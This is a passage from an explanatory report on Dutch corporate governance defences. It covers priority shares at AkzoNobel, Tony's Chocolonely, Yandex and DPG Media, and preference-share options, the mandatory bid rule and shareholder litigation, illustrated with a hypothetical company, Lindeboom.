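Board decisions are harder to undo when they involve outsiders. If Lindeboom's directors sell the filter patents without the approval the articles require, they breach the articles, but the buyer will probably keep the patents. A board's power to represent an NV is in principle unlimited, and article 2:16 protects a counterparty who did not know of a defect in the underlying resolution and had no reason to know. A director appointed by a void resolution of the meeting has no such protection and loses the seat, but can claim damages from the company if they did not suspect the defect.

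The purpose clause offers limited protection. Under Article 2:7, only the company can void a transaction outside its purpose, and only if the other party knew, or should have known without investigating, that the purpose was exceeded. The foundation cannot invoke this rule, and the directors who made the deal are unlikely to invoke it on the company's behalf.

So the foundation has to act before the contract is signed. It can ask for an injunction in summary proceedings, which according to Chambers any shareholder can do when the matter is urgent. But it must hear about the deal in time, so the articles should oblige the board to give it advance notice of every decision on the list. Suing afterwards is unattractive because Dutch law does not allow shareholders to bring claims against directors on the company's behalf.

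### The clauses at AkzoNobel, Arcadis and Aalberts

AkzoNobel's foundation must approve any amendment of the articles and can make binding nominations for both boards, which the general meeting cannot set aside. AkzoNobel says this nomination right dates from 1926, when Dutch law still permitted it, and remains in force. A company that creates a priority share today cannot give it the same right.

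The foundation has said that it will use its nomination right only in exceptional circumstances, in particular when the continuity of the company's management and policies is at stake, for example when a public bid is announced or expected and the bidder and the company have not agreed on it. This statement of intent by the foundation's board limits the right much less than a condition in the articles would. The foundation announced no such restraint on its right to approve amendments.

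The law firm Houthoff lists Arcadis and the industrial group Aalberts, along with AkzoNobel, as companies that had a priority foundation in 2020. Unless the clauses at Arcadis and Aalberts are similarly old, article 2:133 lets their shareholders set aside any binding nomination, however the articles describe it. An approval right over amendments would be as firm at either company as it is at AkzoNobel. Houthoff expects such a foundation to push a bidder towards a negotiated offer, because the bidder can't be sure of full control until the foundation cooperates.

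### How the Axalta merger ends AkzoNobel's priority shares

On 18 November 2025, the day AkzoNobel and Axalta signed their merger agreement, the foundation signed a support agreement with both companies. According to Axalta, the foundation irrevocably agreed to approve new articles under which its priority shares become ordinary shares and all its special rights lapse. It also promised to vote for the merger and against anything likely to delay it. The promise about votes hardly mattered, because the 48 priority shares carry only 38,400 votes. Votes follow nominal value, which is €400 for a priority share and €0.50 for an ordinary share. If the conversion also follows nominal value, the foundation will have 38,400 ordinary shares and no more influence than any other small shareholder.

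AkzoNobel's shareholders approved the new articles "overwhelmingly", according to Rubber World's *Shareholders approve AkzoNobel merger*, but the articles take effect only when the merger does, so the priority shares still exist. Axalta (2026) reported that its shareholders approved the merger on the same day. *Axalta Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market report, says that AkzoNobel's shareholders met again on 2 December and approved the name Axanzo N.V. for the combined company, with completion planned for the first quarter of 2027. Regulators still had to clear the deal. If the merger fails, the old articles and the foundation's rights under them should remain in force. Either company can generally terminate the agreement if the merger has not closed by 18 May 2027, a deadline that can be extended to November if approvals are late.

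The foundation thus gave up a right that nobody could have taken from it, and committed itself to doing so more than eight months before the shareholders voted. That may have been reasonable for a foundation concerned with unwanted bids, since both of AkzoNobel's boards supported the merger. But such an irrevocable promise would be dangerous for a foundation that guards a mission, because its directors could not change their minds if they later learned something alarming about the buyer. The founder can prevent such a promise by writing into the foundation's articles that its board may approve an amendment only after seeing the final text and may not bind itself in advance.

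### Why listed companies have been giving them up

Houthoff attributes the decline of priority shares to companies' wish to show the "openness" of their structures, and says the same companies have mostly kept their preference-share or depositary-receipt foundations. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, writes that many companies eliminated their special shares and foundations after the 2008 revision of the Dutch Corporate Governance Code, and that only a few still had such a foundation. About half the companies in VEB's 2014 count had a preference-share foundation, so CFA Institute's account is wrong, or was soon out of date, for Dutch defences as a whole, though it fits priority shares much better.

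The investors' complaint is clearest at AkzoNobel, where shares with a combined nominal value of €19,200 can block an amendment that every other shareholder wants, and members of the supervisory board control the nominations for their own board. AkzoNobel issued its explanation of the foundation's powers in March 2017, during a takeover fight and shortly before Elliott took it to court, presumably because shareholders were asking what the foundation could do. The Code's low threshold for setting nominations aside addresses the same complaint, and a company that follows it loses most of the defence's protection, even though the defence still looks strong.

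This helps to explain why companies drop the priority share and keep the option on preference shares, which goes unused until a threat appears. A priority share affects ordinary business, such as every appointment or change to the articles, so investors can object to it each year. The choice is sensible for a company worried mainly about takeovers, but a company that wants to protect its purpose would be giving up the more useful device.

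## Priority shares that guard a mission or a public interest

The chocolate maker Tony's Chocolonely created a priority share in 2023, while listed companies were giving theirs up. The company wants to end child labour and other illegal labour in cocoa, and its managers worried that later owners might drop that aim. The Russian technology company Yandex had a priority share while its parent was a Dutch NV, and a foundation holds one in DPG Media, which publishes the newspapers de Volkskrant and Trouw. The veto rights attached to these shares look fairly similar on paper, but very different people have been able to use them.

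### Tony's Chocolonely

A foundation run by three "Mission Guardians" holds a share in Tony's Chocolonely that has no economic value and that the company calls a golden share. Nobody can change the company's mission, core values or five sourcing principles without the guardians' approval. The company lists the principles as buying fully traceable beans, paying farmers a higher price so that they can earn a living income, strengthening their co-operatives, making long-term commitments to them, and training them to grow more and better cocoa. The articles of association already contained the mission, the principles and the managers' duty to uphold them. The share makes it harder for a later majority to delete these provisions.

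This veto covers only the text of the articles. If Tony's cut the extra amount it pays farmers to a few cents, the guardians would have nothing to veto, because the company would still be paying "a higher price" and no clause would have changed. They might also be unable to block a sale of the brand to another company, since Tony's describes the veto only as a power over changes to the articles.

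The guardians have other tools for problems of conduct, which the chief executive set out when he announced the scheme (Lamont (2023), in *Introducing*). They have a right to full transparency from the company and access to everyone it deals with, and employees, farmers or customers can write to them anonymously. They start by investigating and suggesting remedies to management. If that fails, they can publish their criticism on two pages of the company's annual report and in full-page newspaper advertisements in its main markets. As a last resort, they can take the matter to the Enterprise Chamber.

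None of these steps lets the guardians themselves overrule management. The advertisements are probably the strongest threat, because Tony's sells chocolate on the promise of ending exploitation and would lose customers if its guardians publicly accused it of breaking that promise. A company like Lindeboom, which sells equipment to water utilities, would have less to fear from such advertisements.

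The company chose the first three guardians. Seth Goldman, who founded the drinks company Honest Tea and chairs Beyond Meat, leads them. Ikenna Azuike is a broadcaster and former lawyer, and Anne-Wil Dijkstra is a former Tony's executive who ran impact and operations. Dijkstra knows where to look for problems, but she may have to judge practices she helped to introduce, so the company's description of the guardians as "independent" fits the other two better.

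In August 2026, *Tony's Mission Lock*, Tony's Chocolonely's standing description of the scheme, still named the same three guardians. It does not explain who will choose their successors or could remove a guardian. The company claims there that the structure secures its mission "for the rest of eternity", but the articles can still change if the guardians agree, so the claim depends on guardians who have not yet been chosen.

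The guardians do not appear to have refused an amendment, bought an advertisement or gone to court. Their one reported intervention concerns the co-operatives that supply the cocoa. *Tony's Open Chain Impact Report 2024/25*, published by the company's sourcing programme, says that both successful and unsuccessful applicants complained about how the programme had selected new partners for the 2024/25 season. The programme and the guardians together appointed an outside reviewer. On the reviewer's advice, the programme added checks on its selection criteria, standardised its decision procedures and agreed in advance when it would update applicants.

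This is encouraging because suppliers with little bargaining power complained and the process changed before the next season. But the account comes from the programme under review, which says it was comfortable with the outcome and does not name the reviewer. A separate report by the guardians would show whether they had asked for more.

The Dutch tax lawyer Ineke Koele calls this kind of veto share the "light" model of mission protection (Koele, in *Stewardship Ownership Foundation*). In the heavier models, a foundation holds the votes. At the clothing company Patagonia, one body holds the votes and a charitable one receives the money, while many Danish foundations do both. A foundation with most of the votes can replace a board that neglects the mission, but a veto over amendments does not give it that power. The light model is easier to introduce in a company that already has investors,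 because they keep their money and most of their power. Lamont reports that Tony's shareholders, who include its founders and "more classic investors", supported it unanimously.

### Yandex and its Public Interest Foundation

Yandex ran Russia's largest search engine through a Dutch parent company listed on Nasdaq in New York. In November 2019, it proposed a restructuring that would transfer the parent's priority share from the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank to a new Public Interest Foundation and amend the share's terms. *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure* reported that the foundation would have a board of 11 Russian citizens and could stop any person or related group from accumulating more than 10% of the votes.

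That right alone is a complete takeover defence, because a bidder who cannot pass 10% cannot get near control. The foundation also had powers over sensitive data and technology. Yandex told investors that the foundation would have "certain limited governance rights" and no economic ones. *Yandex Proposes Sweeping Restructure to Allay Government Concerns* (Cordell, 2019) described the same share as a veto over "a host of governance functions and business deals". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a few vetoes can cover most of the important decisions.

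Nebius' *Shareholder meetings* lists the papers for the 2019 shareholders' meeting. They include new articles for the Dutch parent, a charter for the foundation, another for a public interest committee, and a new charter and corporate agreement for Yandex LLC, the Russian operating company. The drafters evidently avoided the mistake of Lindeboom's drafter, who relied on the parent's articles alone.

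According to Morgan Lewis, the law firm that advised Yandex, the plan was to form the foundation under newly introduced Russian legislation, so it was not a Dutch *stichting*. A Dutch court could interpret the Dutch company's articles, but it could not use the Dutch rules on foundation directors to remove any of the 11 board members.

Yandex's chairman, John Boynton, said the plan balanced the concerns of the Russian authorities with the interests of shareholders, employees and users. He had some reason to accept it, since Russia was considering limits on foreign ownership of companies like Yandex that might have hurt investors more. But the government could influence the foundation without a formal role in it. The foundation's directors were Russian citizens guarding a Russian public interest under Russian law, and they would have found it hard to refuse a request from the Kremlin. The government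 could therefore still put pressure on the share's holder after the share moved from a state bank to the foundation. Whatever purpose the documents give, control of a veto depends in practice on who can influence the people who exercise it.

No refusal by the foundation is widely known, but it may still deter investors, because those who expect a refusal are unlikely to ask.

The arrangement lost its purpose at the Dutch company in July 2024, when a Russian consortium completed its purchase of the Russian business for $5.4 billion in cash and shares. Cyprus Mail's *Yandex NV renamed Nebius Group after Russia split* (2024) reported that the price included a large discount and that the Dutch company had been renamed Nebius Group. A priority share in Nebius, whatever its formal status, could no longer protect Russian data or technology. The sale put the business under Russian ownership, so a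 foundation set up to limit foreign influence had no obvious reason to oppose it.

Special rights continued in the Russian successor company, outside Dutch law. Yandex's *Shareholder Structure* (2024) lists one preferred share each of types A, B and G and about 379 million ordinary shares, without naming the holders. Yandex (2025) said its management team, which owned 16.3% of the capital, had kept all the special shareholder rights it acquired in the restructuring.

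### The newspaper foundations

Dutch newspaper foundations owned publishers before they held vetoes over them. In March 2009, Stichting Democratie en Media (the Democracy and Media Foundation) owned 90.3% of PCM, the publisher of de Volkskrant and NRC Handelsblad. Advocatie, a legal news site, reported that three other foundations held the rest, one of them with a single share. PCM was in debt, and the Belgian publisher De Persgroep, now DPG Media, offered €100 million for 51%. In May, Advocatie reported that the foundation had approved a sale of 58% for €130 million, after the banks refinancing PCM made further demands.

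The competition authority then allowed the purchase only if NRC Handelsblad and its sister paper nrc.next were sold to someone else, according to ACM's *De Persgroep is conditionally allowed to acquire majority interest in Dutch publishing*. The foundation held 90% of the shares, which gave it far more power than any priority share would have, yet it agreed to give up control. It could have refused De Persgroep, but that would not have paid PCM's debts. A veto could have avoided the regulator's condition only by ending the whole deal.

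Today the foundation's protection comes from a priority share in DPG Media B.V. The text of its rights appears in a proposal that DPG's lawyer sent to the competition authority in June 2025, when DPG wanted to buy the broadcaster RTL Nederland (Wiggers (2025), in *Verbintenissenvoorstel inzake voorgenomen overname van RTL Nederland door DPG*). Under article 13.2 of DPG Media's articles, the board needs the foundation's prior approval before it can:

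- stop publishing de Volkskrant or Trouw;
- sell or otherwise dispose of either paper;
- carry out a merger, demerger or comparable transaction that leads to either result;
- sell or pledge its shares in the companies De Volkskrant B.V. and Trouw B.V.;
- make drastic changes to the identity of either paper.

The article also applies when the board votes the shares it holds in subsidiaries, so DPG could not close Trouw through a decision at a subsidiary. The foundation must also approve any amendment of the articles, so shareholders cannot delete article 13.2 on their own.

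DPG offered to extend the rules on closure and disposal to its other national news titles: the newspaper AD, the news site NU.nl and the broadcaster's news service, RTL Nieuws. The draft also deletes the word "comparable" before "transactions", which removes a possible argument that an unusual deal does not resemble a merger. But the rule on identity still covers only de Volkskrant and Trouw. NU.nl and RTL Nieuws would each get a foundation to protect their identity. AD would get neither the identity rule nor a foundation, and would have to rely on its editorial statute, a binding agreement between the publisher and the newsroom.

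These statutes are a useful model for protecting a policy that is too detailed for the articles. DPG Media's *Annual Editorial Report* says that article 13.5 obliges the board to comply with them. Because the statutes are outside the articles, the parties can revise them without a shareholder vote. However, DPG cannot change them alone, and a board that ignores them breaches the articles. An AI developer could protect its safety policy in the same way.

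At de Volkskrant, Trouw and Het Parool, a foundation also has a casting vote on the choice of editor-in-chief. This gives it some influence over the paper's daily conduct, which a right to block closure does not. An owner can ruin a newspaper without closing it, for example by cutting its staff every year. DPG's proposal addresses this by letting the editor-in-chief take a budget dispute with the board to a committee of three supervisory directors, whose decision binds the board. The works council nominates one of the three and Stichting Democratie en Media another.

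The new foundations for NU.nl and RTL Nieuws would each hold a priority share. Each foundation would have to approve the appointment or dismissal of its title's editor-in-chief, any drastic change to the title's mission and identity, and any closure or sale of the title. DPG would choose two of each foundation's first three directors, those two would choose the third, and the board would then appoint its own successors. Nobody who works for DPG, holds active political office or sits on the board of another DPG foundation could be a director. The directors could talk to the newsroom without DPG's management present.

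Each foundation would get €100,000 at the start and €30,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. The yearly amount is less than half of the €75,000 estimated earlier for a quiet year at Lindeboom's mission foundation, so the directors could expect little pay. A single lawsuit might use up the starting capital.

Wynia's Week, an opinion weekly hostile to the takeover, complained in *Hoe DPG na de inlijving van RTL subtiel een media-monopolie probeert te* that the directors included several "old acquaintances". Being an acquaintance doesn't prove that a director will give way to DPG, but the complaint is hard to answer when the company under supervision appoints the majority of the first board.

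DPG told the authority that it had kept every news title it had taken over. If so, the foundation has never had to decide whether to use the older vetoes to block the closure of de Volkskrant or Trouw. DPG's record does not show whether it kept the titles because of the vetoes or because they were worth keeping.

### Wording, oversight and use

| Share | What the veto protects | Who chose the first board | Outside check on the holder | Reported refusals |
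| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tony's Chocolonely | Mission, core values and five sourcing principles in the articles | The company | None described | None |
| Yandex, from 2019 | A 10% limit on holdings, and sensitive data and technology | Not clear | Russian authorities, in practice | None known |
| DPG: Stichting Democratie en Media | Survival, ownership and identity of named newspapers | Existed before DPG's purchase | None described | None known |
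| DPG: NU.nl and RTL Nieuws (as proposed) | Editor-in-chief, identity, survival and ownership | DPG, for two of three directors | Competition authority, for part of the task | None known |

The clearest clauses name an event that is easy to verify, such as Trouw ceasing publication or an investor passing 10%. Clauses about drastic changes to a newspaper's identity or a "higher price" for cocoa leave much more to the holder's judgement. That discretion lets a conscientious holder act against threats the drafter did not foresee, but it also means that a captured holder can approve almost anything.

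Outside supervision is weakest at Tony's, where the public has no obvious way to complain about the guardians who receive its complaints. DPG's proposal for NU.nl and RTL Nieuws provides stronger supervision. The competition authority could make the two foundations check that both news sites remain free to read and editorially separate, and the foundations could report violations to it. It would not supervise how the foundations use their vetoes over editors or identity.

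None of these vetoes is known to have stopped a determined owner. The 2009 sale of PCM comes closest to a test, although the foundation then held most of the shares, not just a veto. The foundation gave up control because the company needed money, which is also the most likely reason for a mission foundation to give way.

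## Granting the option on preference shares

A priority share takes effect as soon as the company issues it. An option on preference shares needs more preparation, which must be complete before a bidder appears. The company creates a class of preference shares in its articles, the general meeting authorises the option, the board grants it, the company and the foundation sign an option agreement, and a bank promises the foundation a loan.

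### The shares and the shareholders' permission

A company can issue only as many shares as its articles allow, a limit called the authorised capital. Lindeboom has 100 million ordinary shares and wants its foundation to be able to match them, so its articles must allow about 100 million preference shares as well. If they allow only 50 million, the foundation can get at most a third of the votes. To raise that limit during a takeover fight, Lindeboom would have to amend its articles at a meeting the bidder may already dominate. The articles should also leave room for growth, because if Lindeboom later issues another 20 million ordinary shares, the foundation will need 20 million more preference shares to match them.

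The general meeting can delegate its power to issue shares to the board for up to five years. According to Chazen and Werdmuller, companies typically grant the option before they go public, so investors who buy shares later never vote on it. The drug maker Mylan, which moved from Pennsylvania to the Netherlands in early 2015, obtained this delegation before its new Dutch shares reached the public. Its board granted the option that April without asking shareholders again. In October 2015 the American securities regulator began to require a separate shareholder vote on important governance changes in moves like Mylan's, and commentators credited Mylan's defences with prompting the rule.

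The option can outlast the five years because the limit applies to the board's power to grant options, not to an option it has already granted. Timmermans explains that the resolution granting the option takes the place of the resolution to issue the shares. If Lindeboom's board receives its authority in 2027 and grants an option in 2028, it cannot grant another after 2032 without a new authorisation, but the foundation can still exercise the 2028 option in 2040. Chazen and Werdmuller write that the option agreement usually has no end date, and that neither the board nor the shareholders can normally revoke it on their own.

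Investors in ASM International argued that the general meeting had authorised such an option for at most five years, to be used only against a hostile takeover. In 2009 the Enterprise Chamber thought this was at least arguable, given the minutes and the explanation that shareholders had received. It changed its view in 2011, after the Supreme Court had sent the case back, and held that only the text of the resolution counted, and that text contained no such limits.

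Timmermans concludes that an explanation given at the meeting cannot narrow the option, and that the option agreement cannot widen it. Any part of the grant that goes beyond the resolution is void. In his view, the foundation cannot plead ignorance, because it should have read the resolution.

The resolution itself should therefore say that the foundation may exercise the option more than once. Suppose it only authorises an option on 100 million preference shares. The foundation takes them all to stop one bidder, and Lindeboom cancels them a year later. A second bidder will argue that the foundation has used up its option, and a clause in the option agreement allowing repeat exercise may not be enough to answer that argument. Cancelled shares should also not count towards the maximum. PostNL describes its foundation's maximum as the number of ordinary shares minus one, minus any preference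 shares "already issued" to the foundation, which could include cancelled ones. A drafter who borrows this formula should subtract only the preference shares outstanding at the time.

Timmermans advises drafters to keep the resolution and the foundation's purpose clause as general as possible, because describing one situation may exclude another. This is sensible for a takeover defence. He also thinks an emergency could justify issuing the shares even if the resolution does not cover it, but a founder would be unwise to rely on this view, which is hard to reconcile with Timmermans's own point that the text is decisive.

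### Who decides, and who pays

Besides the foundation's call option, some companies used to have a put option, which let them force the foundation to take the shares. Timmermans argues that a put option is hard to reconcile with the foundation's independence, because its board would have no decision to make. Many general meetings also refused to give company boards the power to issue protective shares in this way. The construction company Heijmans, one of the last to have a put option, ended it in 2017.

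The agreement can also give the foundation rights it can use without taking shares. For example, PostNL's foundation may ask the Enterprise Chamber to investigate the company, which is useful when the problem is the company's own conduct rather than a bidder.

When PostNL's foundation exercises its option, it pays a quarter of the nominal value, or €0.02 a share. The other €0.06 falls due if the management board asks for it with the supervisory board's approval. The company has no reason to ask during a takeover fight, but if the foundation were using its votes against management, a demand for the rest could put the foundation in difficulty. A founder who foresees such a conflict should make sure that the foundation's loan covers the full amount or that the company cannot call for the rest without the foundation's consent.

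The foundation's bank charges a commitment fee for keeping the loan available, normally asks for the preference shares as security, and may set strict conditions. The company can cover the fee with a contribution that the foundation doesn't have to repay. The bank can also affect how long the defence lasts. At PostNL, the foundation can normally require a general meeting on cancelling the shares only after six months, but it can do so earlier if the bank demands repayment.

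Because bank loans are expensive, companies have looked for alternatives. The simplest is for the company itself to lend the foundation the money, which comes straight back as payment for the shares. Article 2:98c of the Civil Code permits this, but the shareholders of a listed company must approve the loan by 95% of the votes cast, so an investor with more than 5% of those votes can block it. Timmermans suggests obtaining approval before the listing, when an ordinary majority is enough if at least half the capital is represented, and a two-thirds majority is needed otherwise. The loan must be on fair market terms, and the company must have enough distributable equity to cover it when the foundation draws the money. A company with large accumulated losses might fail this last condition when it needs the defence.

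The food-delivery company Takeaway.com used a separate vehicle to borrow from the company and lend the money on to the foundation. The vehicle must not be a subsidiary of the company, because the restrictions on such loans apply to subsidiaries too. A subsidiary could instead give the foundation a special share and pay a distribution on it when the foundation needs cash. The subsidiary would have to keep that cash in reserve, and its board would have to refuse the payment if making it would leave the subsidiary unable to pay its debts.

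These methods save the commitment fee but make the foundation depend more heavily on the company's finances. Lowering the shares' nominal value reduces the sum the foundation needs. Chazen and Werdmuller say that the nominal value is often as low as one cent. If both classes of Lindeboom's shares had a nominal value of €0.01 instead of €0.10, the foundation would need €250,000 instead of €2.5 million for the same votes. Lowering the nominal value of the preference shares alone would not work, because they would then carry fewer votes.

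### Half the votes and almost none of the profits

Under PostNL's formula, Lindeboom's foundation could take 99,999,999 preference shares for about €2.5 million. Suppose a bidder has bought 60% of the ordinary shares at €40 each, for a total of €2.4 billion. Suppose also that Lindeboom pays out its entire yearly profit of €200 million, and that the preference shares carry a dividend of 6% on the amount the foundation has paid.

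| Holder | Votes before | Votes after | Dividend before | Dividend after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidder (60 million ordinary shares) | 60% | 30% | €120 million | €119.91 million |
| Other shareholders (40 million ordinary shares) | 40% | 20% | €80 million | €79.94 million |
| Foundation (99,999,999 preference shares) | None | 50% | None | €0.15 million |

The bidder still receives nearly all of its dividend but has lost control of the company. It cannot regain control by buying 60% of the new shares, because ordinary shareholders have no right of first refusal on preference shares. Timmermans considers it fair that the foundation pays only the nominal value, because this is market practice and the purpose of the shares is to provide cheap votes temporarily.

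The foundation pays the dividend to the lender as interest, so it does not profit from the shares. When the company cancels the shares, the foundation gets back what it paid and repays the loan. If Lindeboom has neither profits nor reserves to pay the dividend from, the foundation has no money for the interest. A careful lender will consider this risk before agreeing to the loan.

The formula gives the foundation one vote fewer than all the ordinary shareholders combined. They could outvote it only if every one of them attended and voted the same way. If even one ordinary share went unvoted, the vote would be tied and the proposal would fail. A bidder would therefore have to own practically every ordinary share to be sure of outvoting the foundation. This is why Chazen and Werdmuller think a bidder is highly unlikely to complete its purchase while the option exists.

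An American poison pill makes a takeover more expensive. Once a hostile buyer passes a set threshold, the pill typically gives every other shareholder the right to buy new shares at a steep discount, so the buyer's stake loses both value and votes. A Dutch option takes away the buyer's voting control but leaves the value of the stake largely unchanged. An American board adopts the pill itself and can withdraw it when it reaches a deal with the buyer, whereas a Dutch board has given the decision to use the option to a foundation it does not control. The Dutch foundation can also vote its shares when shareholders meet to vote on directors, which makes the option useful against an activist who wants board seats but does not intend to buy the company.

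### The duty to bid at 30%

The duty to bid for all the shares, which stopped Lindeboom's competitor at 29%, would normally apply to the foundation too. The *Wet van 24 mei 2007 tot uitvoering van richtlijn nr. 2004/25/EG* (Staatsblad, 2007) introduced this duty for anyone who obtains at least 30% of the votes in a listed NV, alone or together with allies. Lindeboom's foundation would need about €4 billion to make such a bid. If a holder ignores the duty, the company or any shareholder can ask the Enterprise Chamber to order the bid and to suspend the holder's votes in the meantime.

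The act exempts a protective foundation for at most two years. The foundation must be independent of the company, have the purpose of looking after the interests of the company and its enterprise, and hold the shares to protect the company after somebody has announced a public bid. PostNL and Timmermans both place the exemption in article 5:71 of the current Financial Supervision Act.

The act does not define independence. Timmermans thinks it depends on who sits on the foundation's board, because the minister who introduced the rule referred to an older stock-exchange standard that denied company insiders a majority of the board's votes. He warns that a foundation also puts its independence at risk if the company has any say in whether the foundation exercises the option, keeps the shares or gives them up. He is less worried by clauses that require the company's approval before the foundation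 can amend its articles or dissolve itself, and says they are common.

A mission foundation might not meet the condition about purpose. A foundation whose only purpose is to keep drinking water as Lindeboom's main business does not obviously look after the interests of the company as a whole, and a bidder would certainly argue this. The founder can add the company's interests to the purpose clause, which weakens the mission, or set up two foundations, as Lindeboom did.

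Timing is just as important. Because the competitor that bought 29% of Lindeboom and demanded a new supervisory board had not announced a bid, the foundation would have had to bid for the company itself if it had taken half the votes at that point. It could safely have taken at most 42,857,142 preference shares, which would have given it just under 30% of the enlarged total and cost about €1.1 million.

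This smaller holding still helps the foundation, but does not guarantee that it will win the vote. With 70 million ordinary votes cast at the meeting, the competitor would need slightly more than 6 million of the other shareholders' 41 million votes (15%) if the foundation stayed out. If the foundation votes against it, the competitor needs 27.4 million (67%). An activist with a convincing case might win that many. The option is therefore a much weaker defence against activists than against bidders, unless the activist announces a bid.

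The foundation cannot get around the limit by taking more shares for a short time. The duty lapses if the holder drops below 30% within 30 days without using its votes in that period, but the foundation wants the shares in order to vote. The rule does not apply to a company whose shares do not trade on a regulated market, so a privately held AI developer organised as an NV could give its foundation half the votes at any time.

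### Shareholders who want the option removed

Shareholders who dislike a defence might first ask for a vote on it. The dredging company Boskalis tried this at Fugro, which surveys the ground and seabed for construction and energy projects. Fugro had three takeover defences, and Boskalis objected in particular to the one at a subsidiary. Offshore Energy's *Court Drops Boskalis Claim Against Fugro* reported that Boskalis thought this arrangement could make Fugro lose control of a significant part of its own business. Boskalis did not oppose such foundations in principle, and Timmermans mentions that it had a continuity foundation itself.

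In early 2015 Boskalis held about 20% of Fugro and asked for a non-binding vote at the April meeting on a recommendation that the board do everything possible to end the measure. Fugro refused, but offered to let shareholders discuss the subject and to include Boskalis's explanation with the agenda (correspondence quoted in *Boskalis/Fugro* (2016)). Boskalis went to court. According to VBK's *Reikwijdte agenderingsrecht* (2018), Boskalis always denied wanting to take Fugro over, but the market assumed that it was preparing a bid.

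The district court in The Hague ruled against Boskalis. It treated the recommendation as an attempt to dismantle the defence, which it considered a matter of strategy and therefore for the board to decide (Mondaq, *Dutch court denies shareholder vote on Fugro poison pill*). The court of appeal agreed, and so did the Supreme Court on 20 April 2018. By then Boskalis no longer held a stake in Fugro, having announced the sale of its last 9.38% more than a year earlier (Boskalis, 2017).

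The Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot demand a vote, even a non-binding one, on a matter within the board's authority. They can put the matter on the agenda for discussion, and the board may refuse only in exceptional circumstances. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court Rejects Non-Binding Shareholder Vote on Board Matters* (2018) infers that the chair may also refuse a shareholder's request during the meeting for an informal show of opinion, though most lawyers had previously thought the chair had to allow one. VEB's *Prestaties en waardering* criticises the ruling for preventing even an informal vote.

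The retail investors have a point, because a board can ignore an advisory vote, and shareholders who cannot hold one can only take much more drastic steps, such as dismissing directors. The counterargument is that a board that lost such a vote would find it very hard to carry on as before, so shareholders would in practice be making the decision.

The ruling leaves shareholders in control of some defences. Clifford Chance points out that the general meeting decides on a defence when it requires a shareholder resolution, for instance to amend the articles. Lindeboom's shareholders could not demand a vote on whether the board should try to end the option agreement. They could refuse to authorise a new option, and they could vote on an amendment that removes the preference shares from the articles, provided the articles do not reserve the right to propose one. But refusing a new authorisation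 would not affect the existing option, and the foundation could exercise that option before the vote on the amendment and vote against it. A court might then have to decide whether the foundation had used the option to protect Lindeboom or merely its own position.

Shareholders have a better opportunity to intervene when an option has an end date, because somebody has to renew it. The supermarket group Ahold set up a continuity foundation in 2003 and gave it rights for 15 years, three times the longest period for which a general meeting can authorise a board. The rights were due to expire in 2018, by which time the company had become Ahold Delhaize. The Dutch company lawyer Reitsma (2018) reports in *Can Ahold Delhaize deprive its shareholders of their rights* that Dick Boer, who led the company, said keeping the defence was purely a matter for its two boards in consultation with the foundation,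 and that shareholders did not need to vote. The shareholders' association regretted that the company had not discussed the subject with its shareholders.

Boer's position fits the Fugro ruling if extending an option only maintains a defence. But without an extension the foundation would lose its option, so extending it looks much like granting a new one, which requires the general meeting's authority. The answer should depend on whether the 2003 resolution allowed an extension or the board had a current authorisation that covered it, and Reitsma mentions neither. He thought the shareholders were unlikely to win before the Enterprise Chamber, but saw some value in suing to put pressure on the company.

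A company can avoid this dispute by granting an option with no end date, but shareholders may then never vote on the defence again. A founder who wants them to reconsider it from time to time can set a fixed term and state in the original resolution that only the general meeting may extend that term.

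## Deciding whether to exercise the option, and withdrawing the shares afterwards

The option may go unused for decades, but the foundation's board may have only two weeks to act when a threat appears. A listed Dutch company must announce a general meeting at least 42 days ahead, and only people who hold shares on the record date, 28 days before the meeting, may vote. If Lindeboom's foundation first learns of a plan to replace the supervisory board from the meeting notice, it has 14 days to take its shares.

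The foundation can usually get earlier warning from public sources. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, keeps registers of large shareholdings and announced bids. If the foundation's board reads them, meets Lindeboom's management twice a year and checks that the foundation's bank loan is still available, it will have done some of the preparation before it has to decide whether to exercise the option.

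### Hearing the parties and naming the threat

The foundation will hear from management first, because management knows the company and wants help. It should then meet the bidder without management present, and speak to the works council (the employees' elected body), the unions, some large shareholders and any ministry with an interest. The most useful question for the bidder is what it will promise, for how long, and who could enforce the promise.

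The board then has to connect what it has heard to the foundation's purpose clause. The foundation at the telecoms company KPN has much the same purpose as PostNL's, and its clause covers only threats that conflict with the interests of the company and everyone involved in it. Almost any takeover ends a company's independence, so the board has to explain why that loss would harm those interests, not just point to it.

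Before taking shares, the foundation's board should consider other steps that might work. It can publish its concerns, ask the bidder for written commitments, or announce that it will exercise the option unless talks begin by a certain date. It can also ask the company's board to use the statutory response period, which delays votes on directors. A court may later ask whether taking the shares was proportionate to the threat, and a foundation board that never considered these steps will struggle to show that it was.

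The minutes should record whom the directors heard, what threat they saw, which milder steps they rejected and why, and how they chose the number of shares. The minutes should also state what would have to change for the foundation to give up the shares, because that condition is easier to set before the directors get used to having the votes.

### How many shares to take and how to vote them

The foundation does not have to take the maximum number of preference shares. Lindeboom's competitor has 29 million shares, and holders of 70 million ordinary shares are likely to vote. The table shows three choices, assuming the foundation votes all its preference shares against the competitor.

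| Preference shares taken | Share of all votes | Amount paid | Effect on the proposal to replace the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 million | 22.5% | €0.7 million | Cancels out the competitor's votes, so the other shareholders decide |
| 42.86 million | Just under 30% | €1.1 million | The competitor needs two thirds of the other shareholders' votes |
| 100 million | 50% | €2.5 million | The proposal fails even if every other voter supports it |

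With 29 million shares, the foundation stops the competitor from winning with its own block alone, but leaves the outcome to uncommitted investors. This is much easier to defend in court than taking half the votes, but riskier, because those investors may prefer the competitor's candidates. A foundation convinced that the competitor would ruin the company has good reason to take more shares, provided an announced bid exempts it from the duty to make its own bid on reaching 30% of the votes.

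A foundation can also take the full number of shares and vote only some of them. It can then cast more votes if turnout is higher than expected, though it still formally holds half the votes. On items unrelated to the threat, such as adopting the accounts, it should normally abstain.

### KPN, 2013

KPN's foundation, Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, dates from 1994, when the state privatised the company. According to the foundation, the state also had a special share that let it review decisions that would fundamentally change KPN's structure, but this share was removed from the articles of association in 2006. In the same year, shareholders refused to renew the board's authority to issue preference shares, so KPN could no longer make the foundation take them, and only the foundation could decide whether to exercise its option (Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, *Agreements with KPN*).

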